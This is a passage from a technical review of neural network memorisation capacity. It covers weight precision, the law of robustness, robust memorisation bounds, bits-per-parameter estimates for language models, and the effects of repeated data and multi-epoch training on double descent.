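The study covers many factors but tests only a few settings of each, using about 3,000 GPU hours in total. The capacities it reports are therefore more useful for comparing training procedures than as exact thresholds for other networks.

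### Why training does not find digit-packed weights

Ordinary training can't use weights as long as those in Vardi and colleagues' construction, if only because a 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and the construction needs about 3,100 for CIFAR-10.

The decoder would fail even if the long weights were available at the start. Each time it applies the function φ to read another digit of a number z between 0 and 1, any error in z doubles. Storing z as a 32-bit number introduces an error of up to about 2⁻²⁵, which grows to the size of the signal after about 25 applications, so any later digits are lost.

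More precise arithmetic would remove this obstacle, but gradient descent would still have trouble finding the right digits. The gradient indicates whether a small increase in a weight would raise or lower the loss, which is useful only if the loss keeps changing in the same direction over a full training step. After 20 applications, the decoder's output has 524,288 peaks as z goes from 0 to 1, and changing z by one millionth moves it from a peak to a trough. A step of 0.001 would cross about 500 peaks, so the slope at the start of the step gives almost no information about the loss at the end.

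Smaller steps don't solve the problem. Reaching the hundredth binary digit would require steps smaller than about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, and with steps that small the optimiser could never move far enough to correct the first few digits. Changing one digit at a time is also difficult, because a change that carries over into earlier digits alters the labels of other examples stored in the same weight.

Random variation in training makes such solutions even less likely. Stochastic gradient descent keeps shifting the weights slightly, which overwrites their later digits first. Solutions that need hundreds of exact digits also occupy a tiny fraction of the space of possible weights, so training should almost never find them if, as Wilson argues, it tends to find the solutions that take up the most volume.

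One experiment in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* suggests that ordinary training makes little use of the extra digits in each weight. The experiment replaced 32-bit weights with four times as many 8-bit weights, which kept the total number of bits the same. The 8-bit networks could fit one random label for every four weights, or one per 32 bits, whereas the standard networks fitted fewer than one per 32-bit weight. For the same storage, networks therefore memorised more with many short weights than with fewer long ones. The approach that brings the parameter count down to √n does the opposite, using fewer, longer weights. None of this proves that gradient descent can't memorise n examples with far fewer than n parameters, because a different network might store several labels per weight in a way that is easier to learn.

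## How structured data lower the requirement and smooth fitting raises it

Theorems about memorising every labelling cover the worst case, so they can't explain why real labels are often easier to fit than random ones. A particular dataset may need far fewer parameters, or far more if the fit has to be smooth as well as exact.

### When extra examples cost nothing

Suppose two classes each lie inside a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls are 4 apart. A single threshold unit can separate them with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. The unit has d + 1 parameters, or 3,073 for full-size CIFAR-10 images, whether the clusters hold 50 points or 50 million. If the labels were random, Cover's result would limit the same unit to about 6,000 points.

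Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024), in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, extend this idea to classes with more complicated shapes. Their algorithm takes a dataset with two classes, negative and positive, and builds a network with two hidden layers of threshold units:

1. Draw random hyperplanes, each the boundary of one first-layer unit. Stop when, for every negative point and every positive point, at least one unit outputs 0 for the negative and 1 for the positive.
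2. Pick a negative point at random and find the first-layer units that output 0 for it. Add a second-layer unit that counts how many of these output 1 for a new input. It outputs 1 if the count is lower than for every positive point.
3. Set aside all the negative points for which the new unit outputs 1. Repeat step 2 until no negative points are left.
4. Label an input negative if any second-layer unit outputs 1, and positive otherwise.

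For example, suppose there are negative points at 1, 2 and 8 on a line, and a positive point at 5. First-layer unit A outputs 1 above 3, and unit B outputs 1 below 6. Only A outputs 0 at 1, so if the algorithm picks that point, it adds a second-layer unit that outputs 1 wherever A outputs 0. This unit covers the points at 1 and 2. A second unit, which outputs 1 wherever B outputs 0, covers the point at 8. A thousand more negative points below 3 would need no further units.

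With many random hyperplanes, the number that separate two points is roughly proportional to the distance between them. Each second-layer unit therefore covers roughly a ball around its chosen point that extends to the nearest positive point. The size of the second layer depends on how many of these balls it takes to cover the negative class.

Dirksen and colleagues make this precise with a "mutual covering". They cover each class with balls centred on some of its own points, where each radius must be somewhat smaller than the distance to the nearest centre in the other class. Large balls are enough far from the other class, and only the regions near it need small ones. Let M₋ and M₊ be the numbers of balls, R the largest length of any input, and δ the smallest distance between centres of opposite classes. With high probability, the number of parameters is at most proportional to

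R(d + M₋)(log(2M₋M₊)/δ + ω),

where ω measures how widely the points spread within each ball, relative to the distance to the other class. The number of examples doesn't appear. The same bound even holds for infinite sets, although the proof for those doesn't construct the network.

The bound is useful only if a few balls cover each class. If the classes are so mixed that every point needs its own ball, which tends to happen with random labels, M₋ equals the number of negative points and the bound grows with n again.

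Dirksen and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data and images. For two interleaved half-circles in the plane, the required network stopped growing at around 800,000 points. For telling 1 from 9 in MNIST, the second layer stopped growing as they added images, which fits Spigler and colleagues' suggestion that a network of fixed size might fit any number of digit images. For telling 1 from 8, the second layer grew almost in proportion to the number of images. For most other pairs of digits, it didn't level off completely either, perhaps because MNIST has too few images to show the limit or because noisy images of different digits overlap.

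Even when the second layer levels off, the network is still large. The first layer in these MNIST tests had 5,000 units with 785 parameters each, or 3.9 million parameters, about 56 times the number of images in the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10 the second layer was also very large relative to the number of images, perhaps because balls in pixel space describe photographs badly. The algorithm can also miss simple structure. When two classes lie on parallel lines that are closer together than neighbouring points on each line, it gives every negative point its own unit, although one flat boundary would separate the classes.

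### The law of robustness

An exact fit can change abruptly between training points, so that a tiny alteration to an image changes the prediction. The Lipschitz constant L of a function measures this. It is the largest change in output per unit of distance moved by the input. Bubeck and Sellke prove a lower bound on L, which they call the universal law of robustness, under three main assumptions:

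- **Noisy labels.** Even when the input is known, the label has some variance σ² > 0 on average. The model fits part of this noise, so its mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε.
- **Spread-out inputs.** The inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, which means that any function that changes slowly is almost constant on nearly all of them.
- **Bounded weights.** No weight exceeds some fixed power of n and d, and a small change in the weights has a limited effect on the output.

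Then, with high probability, every function with p parameters that fits the data this well satisfies

L ≥ (ε/σ)√(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Keeping L at a moderate fixed value therefore takes about nd parameters, d times as many as the equation count for an ordinary fit with one output.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5 × 10⁸. If we also leave out ε/σ, the lower bound on L is about 55 with 50,000 parameters, 18 with 500,000 and 1 with 154 million.

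Isoperimetry is a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including uniformly random points on a sphere. For a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the first coordinate can be anything from −1 to 1, but its standard deviation is only about 0.018. In general, the condition requires that

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²))

for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, where c is a constant.

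### Counting smooth functions

The proof first bounds the probability that a single function f, fixed before the data are drawn, fits them. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random. The average of f is at least 1 away from one of these values, so by isoperimetry f takes that value with probability at most about e^(−d/L²), leaving out constants. About half the training points have that label, and f must take the rare value at all of them, which happens with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²).

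With N candidate functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless

ln N ≥ nd/L².

A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, but a finite grid can approximate them. If each of p weights lies between −1 and 1 and the grid has steps of 0.001, the number of grid points N is about 2,000^p, so ln N is about 7.6p. Every network is close to one on the grid, and their outputs are nearly equal if the grid is fine enough. Replacing ln N with p gives the law, p ≥ nd/L², up to logarithmic factors.

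If the weights had no limit, the grid would be infinite. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can then fail. Their example is a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter, which selects a function from an enormous built-in list. Some value of this parameter fits at least three-quarters of the random labels on up to 2^d/100 points, while L stays at most proportional to d^(3/2). The law with p = 1 would require L to be about √(nd), which is larger once n exceeds d². The law also doesn't cover the digit-packed networks of Vardi and colleagues, because their weights grow faster than any power of n.

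The figure of nd can't be much lower in general. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, so a function can have a smooth bump of radius 1 at each training point, whose height equals the label. No bump reaches another training point, so the fit is exact. Storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 153,650,000 for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

The factor of d depends on the inputs being spread out. For arbitrary inputs in a bounded region, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only that L must be at least about √(n/p). That bound falls to about 1 at p = n, so it does not imply that smooth fitting needs more than about one parameter per example.

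L also isn't a good measure for classifiers, because halving all the scores halves L without changing any prediction. In *The Price of Robustness*, Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Under similar assumptions about noise and inputs, they prove that a classifier that fits part of the noise can keep this distance large only if it has about nd parameters. With p close to n, the average distance is at most about 1/√d, or 0.018 for inputs of length 1 with d = 3,072. Their proof covers finite collections of classifiers, such as networks with weights of fixed precision, and they extend it to continuous weights using a stronger measure based on the scores.

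### The effective dimension of images

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Bubeck and Sellke expect real images to lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, so they suggest replacing d with an effective dimension. For some surfaces, the law provably holds with the surface's own dimension in place of d.

Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had 40 dimensions, nd would fall from 154 million to 2 million. But these estimates may be too low for this purpose, because a surface confined to a smaller region behaves as if it had more dimensions. For MNIST, they allow for between 15 and 150 dimensions, which gives 0.9 to 9 million parameters for its 60,000 training images.

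They compare this range with an experiment by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks on MNIST to resist small, deliberate alterations to the images. Accuracy on altered test images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. These sizes are closer to the law's range than to one parameter per image. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured accuracy on test images, while the law concerns training error and L.

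For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values and predict that robust models need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. At the time, networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters. But they also cite an estimate of 40 dimensions, which would make nd only about 6 × 10⁸, within the range of those existing networks. The prediction depends almost entirely on a dimension that nobody has measured reliably, and Bubeck and Sellke call the discussion "highly speculative".

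### Correct labels throughout a ball

Robust memorisation also requires more than an exact fit, because the network must give the correct label everywhere in a ball around each training point. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) describes the size of the balls by a ratio ρ, the radius divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels. At ρ = 1, the closest balls with different labels would touch.

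Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the d weights needed to read the input, they prove that the following numbers of parameters are enough for any n distinct points:

- √n, if ρ is at most 1/(5n√d)
- nd^(1/4)ρ^(1/2), if ρ is between that value and 1/(5√d), with errors allowed on an arbitrarily small share of each ball
- nd²ρ⁴, if ρ is larger

They also prove lower bounds. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, including the input weights but leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

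| Ratio ρ | Parameters some datasets need | Parameters that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.001 | 3,300 | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |

Robust memorisation needs no extra parameters when the balls are very small, but robustness at that scale is of no use for CIFAR-10. The √n result requires ρ to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸, and a ball of that size is narrower than a thousandth of one brightness step in one pixel, so it contains no other image that the file format can represent.

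The lower bounds for larger balls come from the width of the first layer. In one example dataset, d points each lie at distance 1 from the origin along a different axis and share one label, while the origin has another. A first layer with m units ignores movement in at least d − m dimensions, and some axis point lies within √(m/d) of this ignored space. If the balls are large enough, the ball around that axis point and the ball around the origin contain a pair of points that differ only in an ignored direction. The network gives both points the same label, so it mislabels one. Avoiding this error takes at least ρ²d first-layer units, or 768 when ρ = 0.5 and d = 3,072. Their input weights and constants alone number about 2.4 million.

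*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) shows that if the width k is less than d, there are datasets for which the ball radius, divided by the smallest distance between classes, can't exceed 2,416 × n^(−2/k), however deep the network is. Keeping the radius fixed as n grows therefore requires a width proportional to log n, which is also enough if the radius is small. This means the 12-unit-wide networks of Vardi and colleagues can't stay robust as n keeps growing. But the constant is so large that for k = 12 the bound has no effect until n passes about 10²², so it doesn't rule out robust networks of that width for 50,000 images.

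### The law and the second descent

The law of robustness fits part of the double-descent pattern, because it requires models that can barely fit noisy data to be rough but allows larger ones to be smooth. In Cheng and Spiegel's experiment with random CIFAR-10 labels, test loss peaked near 76,000 parameters, where √(nd/p) is about 45. At 878,000 parameters, √(nd/p) is about 13, so the law allows a smoother network well before p reaches nd.

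But √(nd/p) falls steadily as p increases, so it has no peak at the interpolation threshold. The law also doesn't cover models that fit noiseless labels, yet Belkin and colleagues found a peak without label noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of a task as noise, but they haven't proved a version of the law for this case.

The law also doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth fit when one exists. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, prove that random-feature models remain non-robust however many parameters they have. But under the lazy-training approximation, networks with certain activation functions become robust at the smallest parameter count the law allows. Belkin and colleagues found their clearest second descent in random-feature models. The two studies used different settings, but together they suggest that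 test error can fall after the peak without the model becoming robust.

Trained deep networks become smoother past the interpolation threshold. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) measured how steeply the outputs of convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers change at the training images, which came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The average steepness rose with width up to the threshold and then fell, closely following test error. An upper bound on L, calculated from the layers' weights, showed the same pattern for the convolutional networks and ResNets. Gamba and colleagues also prove that steepness with respect to the weights limits steepness with respect to the input, which could explain why flat solutions are smoother. These correlations support Belkin and colleagues' smoothness explanation but don't show that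 smoothness lowers test error.

A smooth fit can predict very badly. The function made of bumps fits every training label, but a new random point on the sphere is almost always more than 1 away from all the training points. The function outputs 0 at such a point, whatever the correct label is.

Noisy labels also leave a gap between training and test error, however smooth the fit. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) calculates this gap when an adversary may move each input a short distance. If σ² = 0.04, L = 1 and the adversary can move inputs by 0.1, an exact fit has a squared error of at most 0.01 on the altered training inputs and at least σ², or 0.04, on test inputs.

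Bubeck and Sellke prove that smoothness limits the gap between training and test loss. For a bounded loss, the gap is at most about L√(p/(nd)) or 1/√n, whichever is larger, ignoring constants and logarithms. With L = 1, this is a useful guarantee when p is much smaller than nd. But a model that fits the noise has a gap of at least ε, so L√(p/(nd)) must be at least about ε, which is another way to derive the law. Once a model has enough parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly, the bound is too weak to guarantee that it predicts well.

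## Capacity measured in bits in language models

The number of examples is a reasonable measure of capacity for CIFAR-10, where every image carries one label from the same ten classes. It works badly for text, because passages differ in length and predictability. A page of random digits takes far more bits to store than a page that repeats one word. Language model researchers therefore often measure capacity in bits.

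### Measuring memorisation by compression

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in a text gives the probability q of the whole text. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use the model to encode the text in about −log₂ q bits, so texts with higher probability have shorter codes.

Suppose each token is chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without a model, a token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to encode. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, encoding it takes 1 bit, so the model supplies the other 10. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so those 10 bits must come from the training data.

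With real text, a short code doesn't prove that the model has memorised anything. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and then states the answer. A model that has learned to multiply can predict the digits without storing them. To separate the two, they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the source. If the reference gives a text the probability q_ref, then

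bits memorised = log₂ max(q, q_ref) − log₂ q_ref.

For example, if a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If it takes 220 bits with the trained model, that model has memorised none of it. Morris and colleagues call this quantity unintended memorisation, and use "generalisation" for what the model has learned about the source.

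For random tokens, the correct reference is known exactly because every token is equally likely. For text, Morris and colleagues use a reference model trained on much more data of the same kind. The estimate of memorisation therefore depends on the reference model, since a weak one makes general knowledge look like memorisation.

### About 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of 64 tokens. They varied the number of sequences in the dataset and trained each model for a million steps with a batch size of 2,048. The models memorised small datasets completely, but on larger ones the total number of memorised bits levelled off. The researchers took the highest total each model reached as its capacity. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

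One of the models had 6.86 million parameters and a capacity of 25.1 million bits. A random sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, so the model could hold about 35,650 sequences, or one for every 192 parameters. When the dataset is too large to fit, the model still stores about the same total number of bits, spread over more sequences. With 71,300 sequences, it would store about half of each.

The transformers stored more bits per parameter than the convolutional network of Cheng and Spiegel, even though they needed 192 parameters per sequence and the convolutional network needed only about 1.5 per random CIFAR-10 label. A label from ten classes carries only 3.32 bits, so the convolutional network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter.

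Morris and colleagues also tested the effect of sequence length directly. They kept the number of sequences at 4,096 and varied their length, using a model with about 670,000 parameters. The model memorised nearly all the information in sequences of up to 32 tokens, which came to 1.44 million bits at 32 tokens. With 64 tokens or more, the amount memorised levelled off at 2.3 to 2.4 million bits. The smaller of the model's capacity and the dataset's information predicted the amount memorised with an average error of 1.7%.

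Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, which is further evidence that ordinary training makes little use of extra digits. Capacity also varied with the shape of the model, from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision, so 3.6 is a typical value and not a constant.

These capacities are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss better solutions or need more time to reach them. A model trained on 8 million sequences for a million steps processed each sequence only about 256 times, and it stored less than the same model did when trained on smaller datasets. Morris and colleagues expect that the amount stored would have kept rising with more training.

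### Double descent as the dataset outgrows the model

When model capacity and dataset size are both measured in bits, the threshold should occur where they are equal. Morris and colleagues tested this by adding data while keeping the model fixed, the same change that made some of Nakkiran and colleagues' translation models worse. On random sequences, test loss rose as the dataset's size in bits approached the model's capacity, and fell once the dataset exceeded it.

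They repeated the experiment with deduplicated 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They measured the information in the text by how far the reference model could compress it. Test loss again peaked where information roughly equalled capacity, which their models reached at around 100,000 passages.

A capacity measured on random tokens predicted the double descent peak for ordinary text. This improves on effective model complexity (EMC), which an experimenter can measure only by training on the data in question. The prediction still requires measuring the capacity of the same kind of model, and training the model long enough to reach its capacity.

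Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer memorise each example separately has to share information between examples, and that this makes it generalise. Some of their results on text fit this explanation. Unintended memorisation fell as the dataset grew past the model's capacity. When trained on the largest datasets, the model was no better at completing training passages from their first 32 tokens than passages it had never seen.

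The results on random sequences are harder to explain this way, because the sequences share no information and test loss still fell after the peak. It could only fall back towards 11 bits per token, the loss from treating every token as equally likely. The simplest explanation is that a model with more training data than it can memorise predicts its training tokens less confidently, and so makes fewer confident mistakes on new ones, which lowers test loss without any generalisation.

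The explanation also covers only the side of the peak where the dataset exceeds the model's capacity. When researchers enlarge the model instead of the dataset, the second descent happens where the model has spare capacity, so it doesn't have to share information between examples. Cheng and Spiegel removed the peak for random labels by averaging over many weight settings, without changing the size of the network or the dataset, so a full model isn't enough to produce this kind of peak, though it may be necessary.

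### Memorising and generalising at different speeds

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether spare capacity leads a model to memorise. A network groks when it fits its training set early but predicts new examples correctly only much later. Song and Ye trained small transformers on half of all possible questions in division modulo a prime number.

For the prime 113 there are 6,328 training questions. If the answers were random, they would carry about 43,300 bits, which would fit in about 55,000 parameters by Song and Ye's capacity measurement. Networks somewhat larger than that had enough capacity to memorise the answers first, but they learned the rule with no delay between fitting the training questions and answering new ones.

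The delay appeared only in larger networks, near the size at which memorising random labels became as fast as learning the rule. Across ten primes, the size at which the two speeds matched had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, although it was typically about 48% larger. A network can therefore generalise long before it runs out of capacity, if learning the rule is faster than memorising the examples.

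Memorising is slow when a network is close to its capacity. The formula Song and Ye fitted to their measurements gives about 37 passes through the data to memorise random labels that take up a tenth of the network's capacity, and about 3,100 for labels that take up half. The networks were tiny and the task was artificial, but the result suggests why training time has such a large effect on measured thresholds.

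### Facts and random labels

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a language model can store. They invented people with random birth dates (67,200 possibilities), birth cities (200), universities (300), subjects (100) and employers (263), and trained models on short biographies of them. Together with a random pronoun, these choices carry about 48 bits per person. In a dataset of a million people, recording which names occur adds about 7 bits per person, for a total of roughly 55 million bits.

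After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, so storing the facts about a million people would take about 27 million parameters. With only 100 exposures, models stored 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

A model's capacity for one part of its training data depends on the rest of the data. When seven-eighths of the training tokens came from useless text, capacity for the useful facts fell further, by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures but only 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the factor of 20 to 2.

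*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the results for facts and random tokens into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

Song and Ye found a rate of 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the rate that Morris and colleagues found. They used transformers with about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters and gave each random sequence of four tokens a random label from 115 possibilities. The 95% interval for these networks is 0.77 to 0.83.

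The studies use different tasks and count different information towards capacity. Morris and colleagues' models predict all 64 tokens of a sequence, and every predicted token counts. Song and Ye's models predict one label from four input tokens, and only the label counts, although the network must also distinguish the inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts in their biographies. The biographies use randomly chosen sentence templates, so the model does not need to store the exact wording.

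Training probably matters at least as much. Song and Ye used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a strong penalty on large weights. Both make memorising harder. They also stopped a run after 100 passes without a clear improvement, while Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps regardless of improvement.

The scoring can lower the figure too. Song and Ye summed log₂ 115 + log₂ q over the examples, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A confident mistake makes this sum much smaller and can make it negative. They also scored the final weights, which may have stored less than the weights from earlier in training. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

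### 50,000 random labels at each rate

The 50,000 random labels for CIFAR-10 carry about 166,000 bits. Dividing by each rate gives the number of parameters that would hold them:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters for 166,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 46,000 |
| Facts, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 83,000 |
| Facts, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 166,000 |
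| Random labels (Song and Ye) | 0.785 | 212,000 |

The last row is an extrapolation, because 212,000 parameters is about ten times the size of the largest network whose capacity Song and Ye measured.

All four rates come from transformers trained on tokens, so they may not apply to image classifiers. The convolutional network that reached its threshold near 76,000 parameters falls inside the range, but the fully connected network of Zhang and colleagues falls far outside it, at no more than 0.14 bits per parameter. That network might have shown a higher capacity with a larger set of labels. Even 46,000 parameters is more than four times the minimum of 10,382 calculated by counting bits for 16-bit weights.

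### Models trained on trillions of tokens

Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 29 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or one bit for every 520 training tokens.

If each token carries 2 bits that general knowledge of language can't predict, the training set holds about 1,000 times as much information as the model can store. A model would need roughly 8 trillion parameters, and many passes over the text, to reach the point where capacity equals information. The 8-billion-parameter model is therefore well on the data-rich side of the double descent peak.

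Studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find double descent. A simpler explanation than early stopping may be that the models have too little capacity to memorise their training data. A common recipe uses 20 training tokens per parameter, which leaves less than a fifth of a bit of capacity per token. Such runs also usually use each token only once, so the model has no chance to fit its training set exactly.

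The shortage of capacity also makes it hard to tell whether a model trained on a particular passage. In a membership inference test, an investigator guesses that a passage was in the training set if the model's loss on it is low. Morris and colleagues scored the guesses with F1, a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5 in their tests. The score for a model with 1.56 billion parameters was 0.96 when they trained it on 19 million passages and 0.55 when they trained it on 171 million, or about 7 tokens per parameter. Their fitted formula predicts a score of 0.5 at 100 tokens per parameter or more, and the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

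These capacity figures are averages, and a model doesn't spread its capacity evenly over real text. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English web text than it could hold and found that it memorised passages with rare words the most. Seventeen of the 20 most memorised passages contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

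Repetition can have a similar effect. A million passages of 64 tokens, at 5 bits per token, carry 320 million bits, about 1% of the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. The model therefore has ample room to memorise passages that occur hundreds of times in the training data, even though it can't memorise the average passage. The results for facts suggest that the number of exposures matters more for these repeated passages than the total capacity.

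### When part of the data repeats

Repeated text can also make a language model worse at predicting new text. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from repeating a small subset. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the subset and the number of repeats.

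Repeating a large subset a few times or a tiny subset a great many times did little harm, while intermediate cases did the most. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated about 100 times, which raised its test loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters. This peak in test loss occurred where the loss on the repeated subset approached zero, as at an interpolation threshold. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, test loss also fell, rose and fell again during a single training run.

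Repeated data harmed copying most. With 3% repeated data, the worst case reduced test performance by no more than a 15% cut in model size would, but it reduced the ability to copy a repeated paragraph as much as cutting the model to a third of its size. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks where the model can only just memorise the repeated subset and must use much of its capacity to do so.

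Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reran the experiment with training sets that grew with the model. The loss again peaked, at 1% to 4% above the loss without repetition. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. A run without repeats could have reached the same loss with 67% of the computation. A model with 34 million parameters did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens.

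These figures make it possible to check the capacity explanation. At 5 bits per token and 3.6 bits per parameter, the worst subset would fill the following share of each model:

| Parameters | Repeated subset (tokens) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 100 million | 17% |
| 344 million | 4.5 million | 2% |
| 34 million | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Chudnovsky and colleagues trained the two smaller models, which performed worst when the repeated text needed only a small share of their capacity. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the shares would be about 7% and 0.7%. Losing that capacity might still hurt performance, because the model also has to learn from the other 90% of its data. But the share differs tenfold between the two models, so the peak doesn't occur at a fixed share of capacity.

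They offer a statistical explanation instead, using linear regression with exact copies of some examples. Their model uses only some of the features that determine the label, so the missing ones again act as noise. An example that occurs R times counts R times in the squared error. A few copies hardly change the fit, and a handful of examples can distort it in only a handful of directions, however often they occur. A moderately large set of heavily repeated examples can distort the fit more than either. In simulations, test error peaks at an intermediate number of repeats even in this linear model.

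### Training for many epochs

The supply of good text grows more slowly than computing power, so developers increasingly train for several epochs, or full passes through the dataset. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), Chai and Xiong found that a token in the second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, and that tokens in later epochs are worth less. On a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

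They compared each run with one of the same length on fresh data. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte of text, was about

0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) × p/(unique tokens).

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) uses z itself, multiplied by a constant, in the simplest version of its formula. If tokens carry similar amounts of information, p/(unique tokens) is proportional to the model's capacity divided by the information in its data, which is the ratio Morris and colleagues use to locate the peak. But the penalty in both formulas keeps rising as the ratio grows, so neither allows for a second descent. Chai and Xiong trained models with up to about three parameters per unique token, which should be enough to hold the text at 3.6 bits per parameter, but no run lasted more than 16 epochs.

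Longer training has generally worsened results. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes a model trained repeatedly on mathematical text. Its accuracy peaked at around 50 epochs, then fell sharply in a run of up to 180 epochs.

A few language models show a second descent. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, made about 24,000 training runs with models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. For a fixed amount of data, test loss usually followed a U-shape as the models grew, but a minority of runs showed double descent, including some of those with the most epochs. The researchers assumed a single descent when they fitted their formula and cut off the second peak in those runs, so the formula can't predict where double descent will occur. The absence of double descent from other fitted formulas is therefore weak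 evidence that it doesn't exist.

Regularisation can remove the rise in test loss. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each. When they also tuned the penalty on large weights for each size, the best value was up to about 30 times the usual one, and test loss fell steadily with size towards an estimated limit of 3.43 nats per token. Kim and colleagues point out that this agrees with the theory of ridge regression, in which the best penalty removes the peak. Lovelace and colleagues found that a penalty ten times the usual one cut the overfitting constant in their formula by about 70%.

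These experiments covered the model sizes where a peak might occur, judging by the bit count. A loss of 3.43 nats is about 4.9 bits, so 200 million tokens carry at most about a billion bits, which would fill a model with 275 million parameters. Kim and colleagues' models ranged from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. But their best runs lasted only 8 or 16 epochs, far fewer than the hundreds of exposures models needed to fill their capacity with facts. Choosing the best number of epochs is also a form of early stopping, so the lack of a peak in these runs doesn't contradict Morris and colleagues.

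Averaging several models also helps, as it does with image classifiers. Kim and colleagues found that averaging three models with 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss than they estimated a single model of any size could reach. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), Yang, Miao and Bordelon trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Test loss fell until about 9 to 14 epochs, then rose. Averaging several models made the rise smaller and moved the lowest point to a later epoch. For the same amount of computation, the average of four models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than a single model twice as wide.

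To explain this, Yang and colleagues analysed a random-feature model with noiseless labels. For an average of m models trained on the same data, the expected test error is

A + (V − A)/m,

where V is the expected squared error of one model and A is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. When p = n, A stays bounded during long training, but V grows in proportion to the square root of training time. Averaging divides the growing part by m, so it pays to train longer. When p and n differ by a fixed ratio, this unlimited growth doesn't occur.

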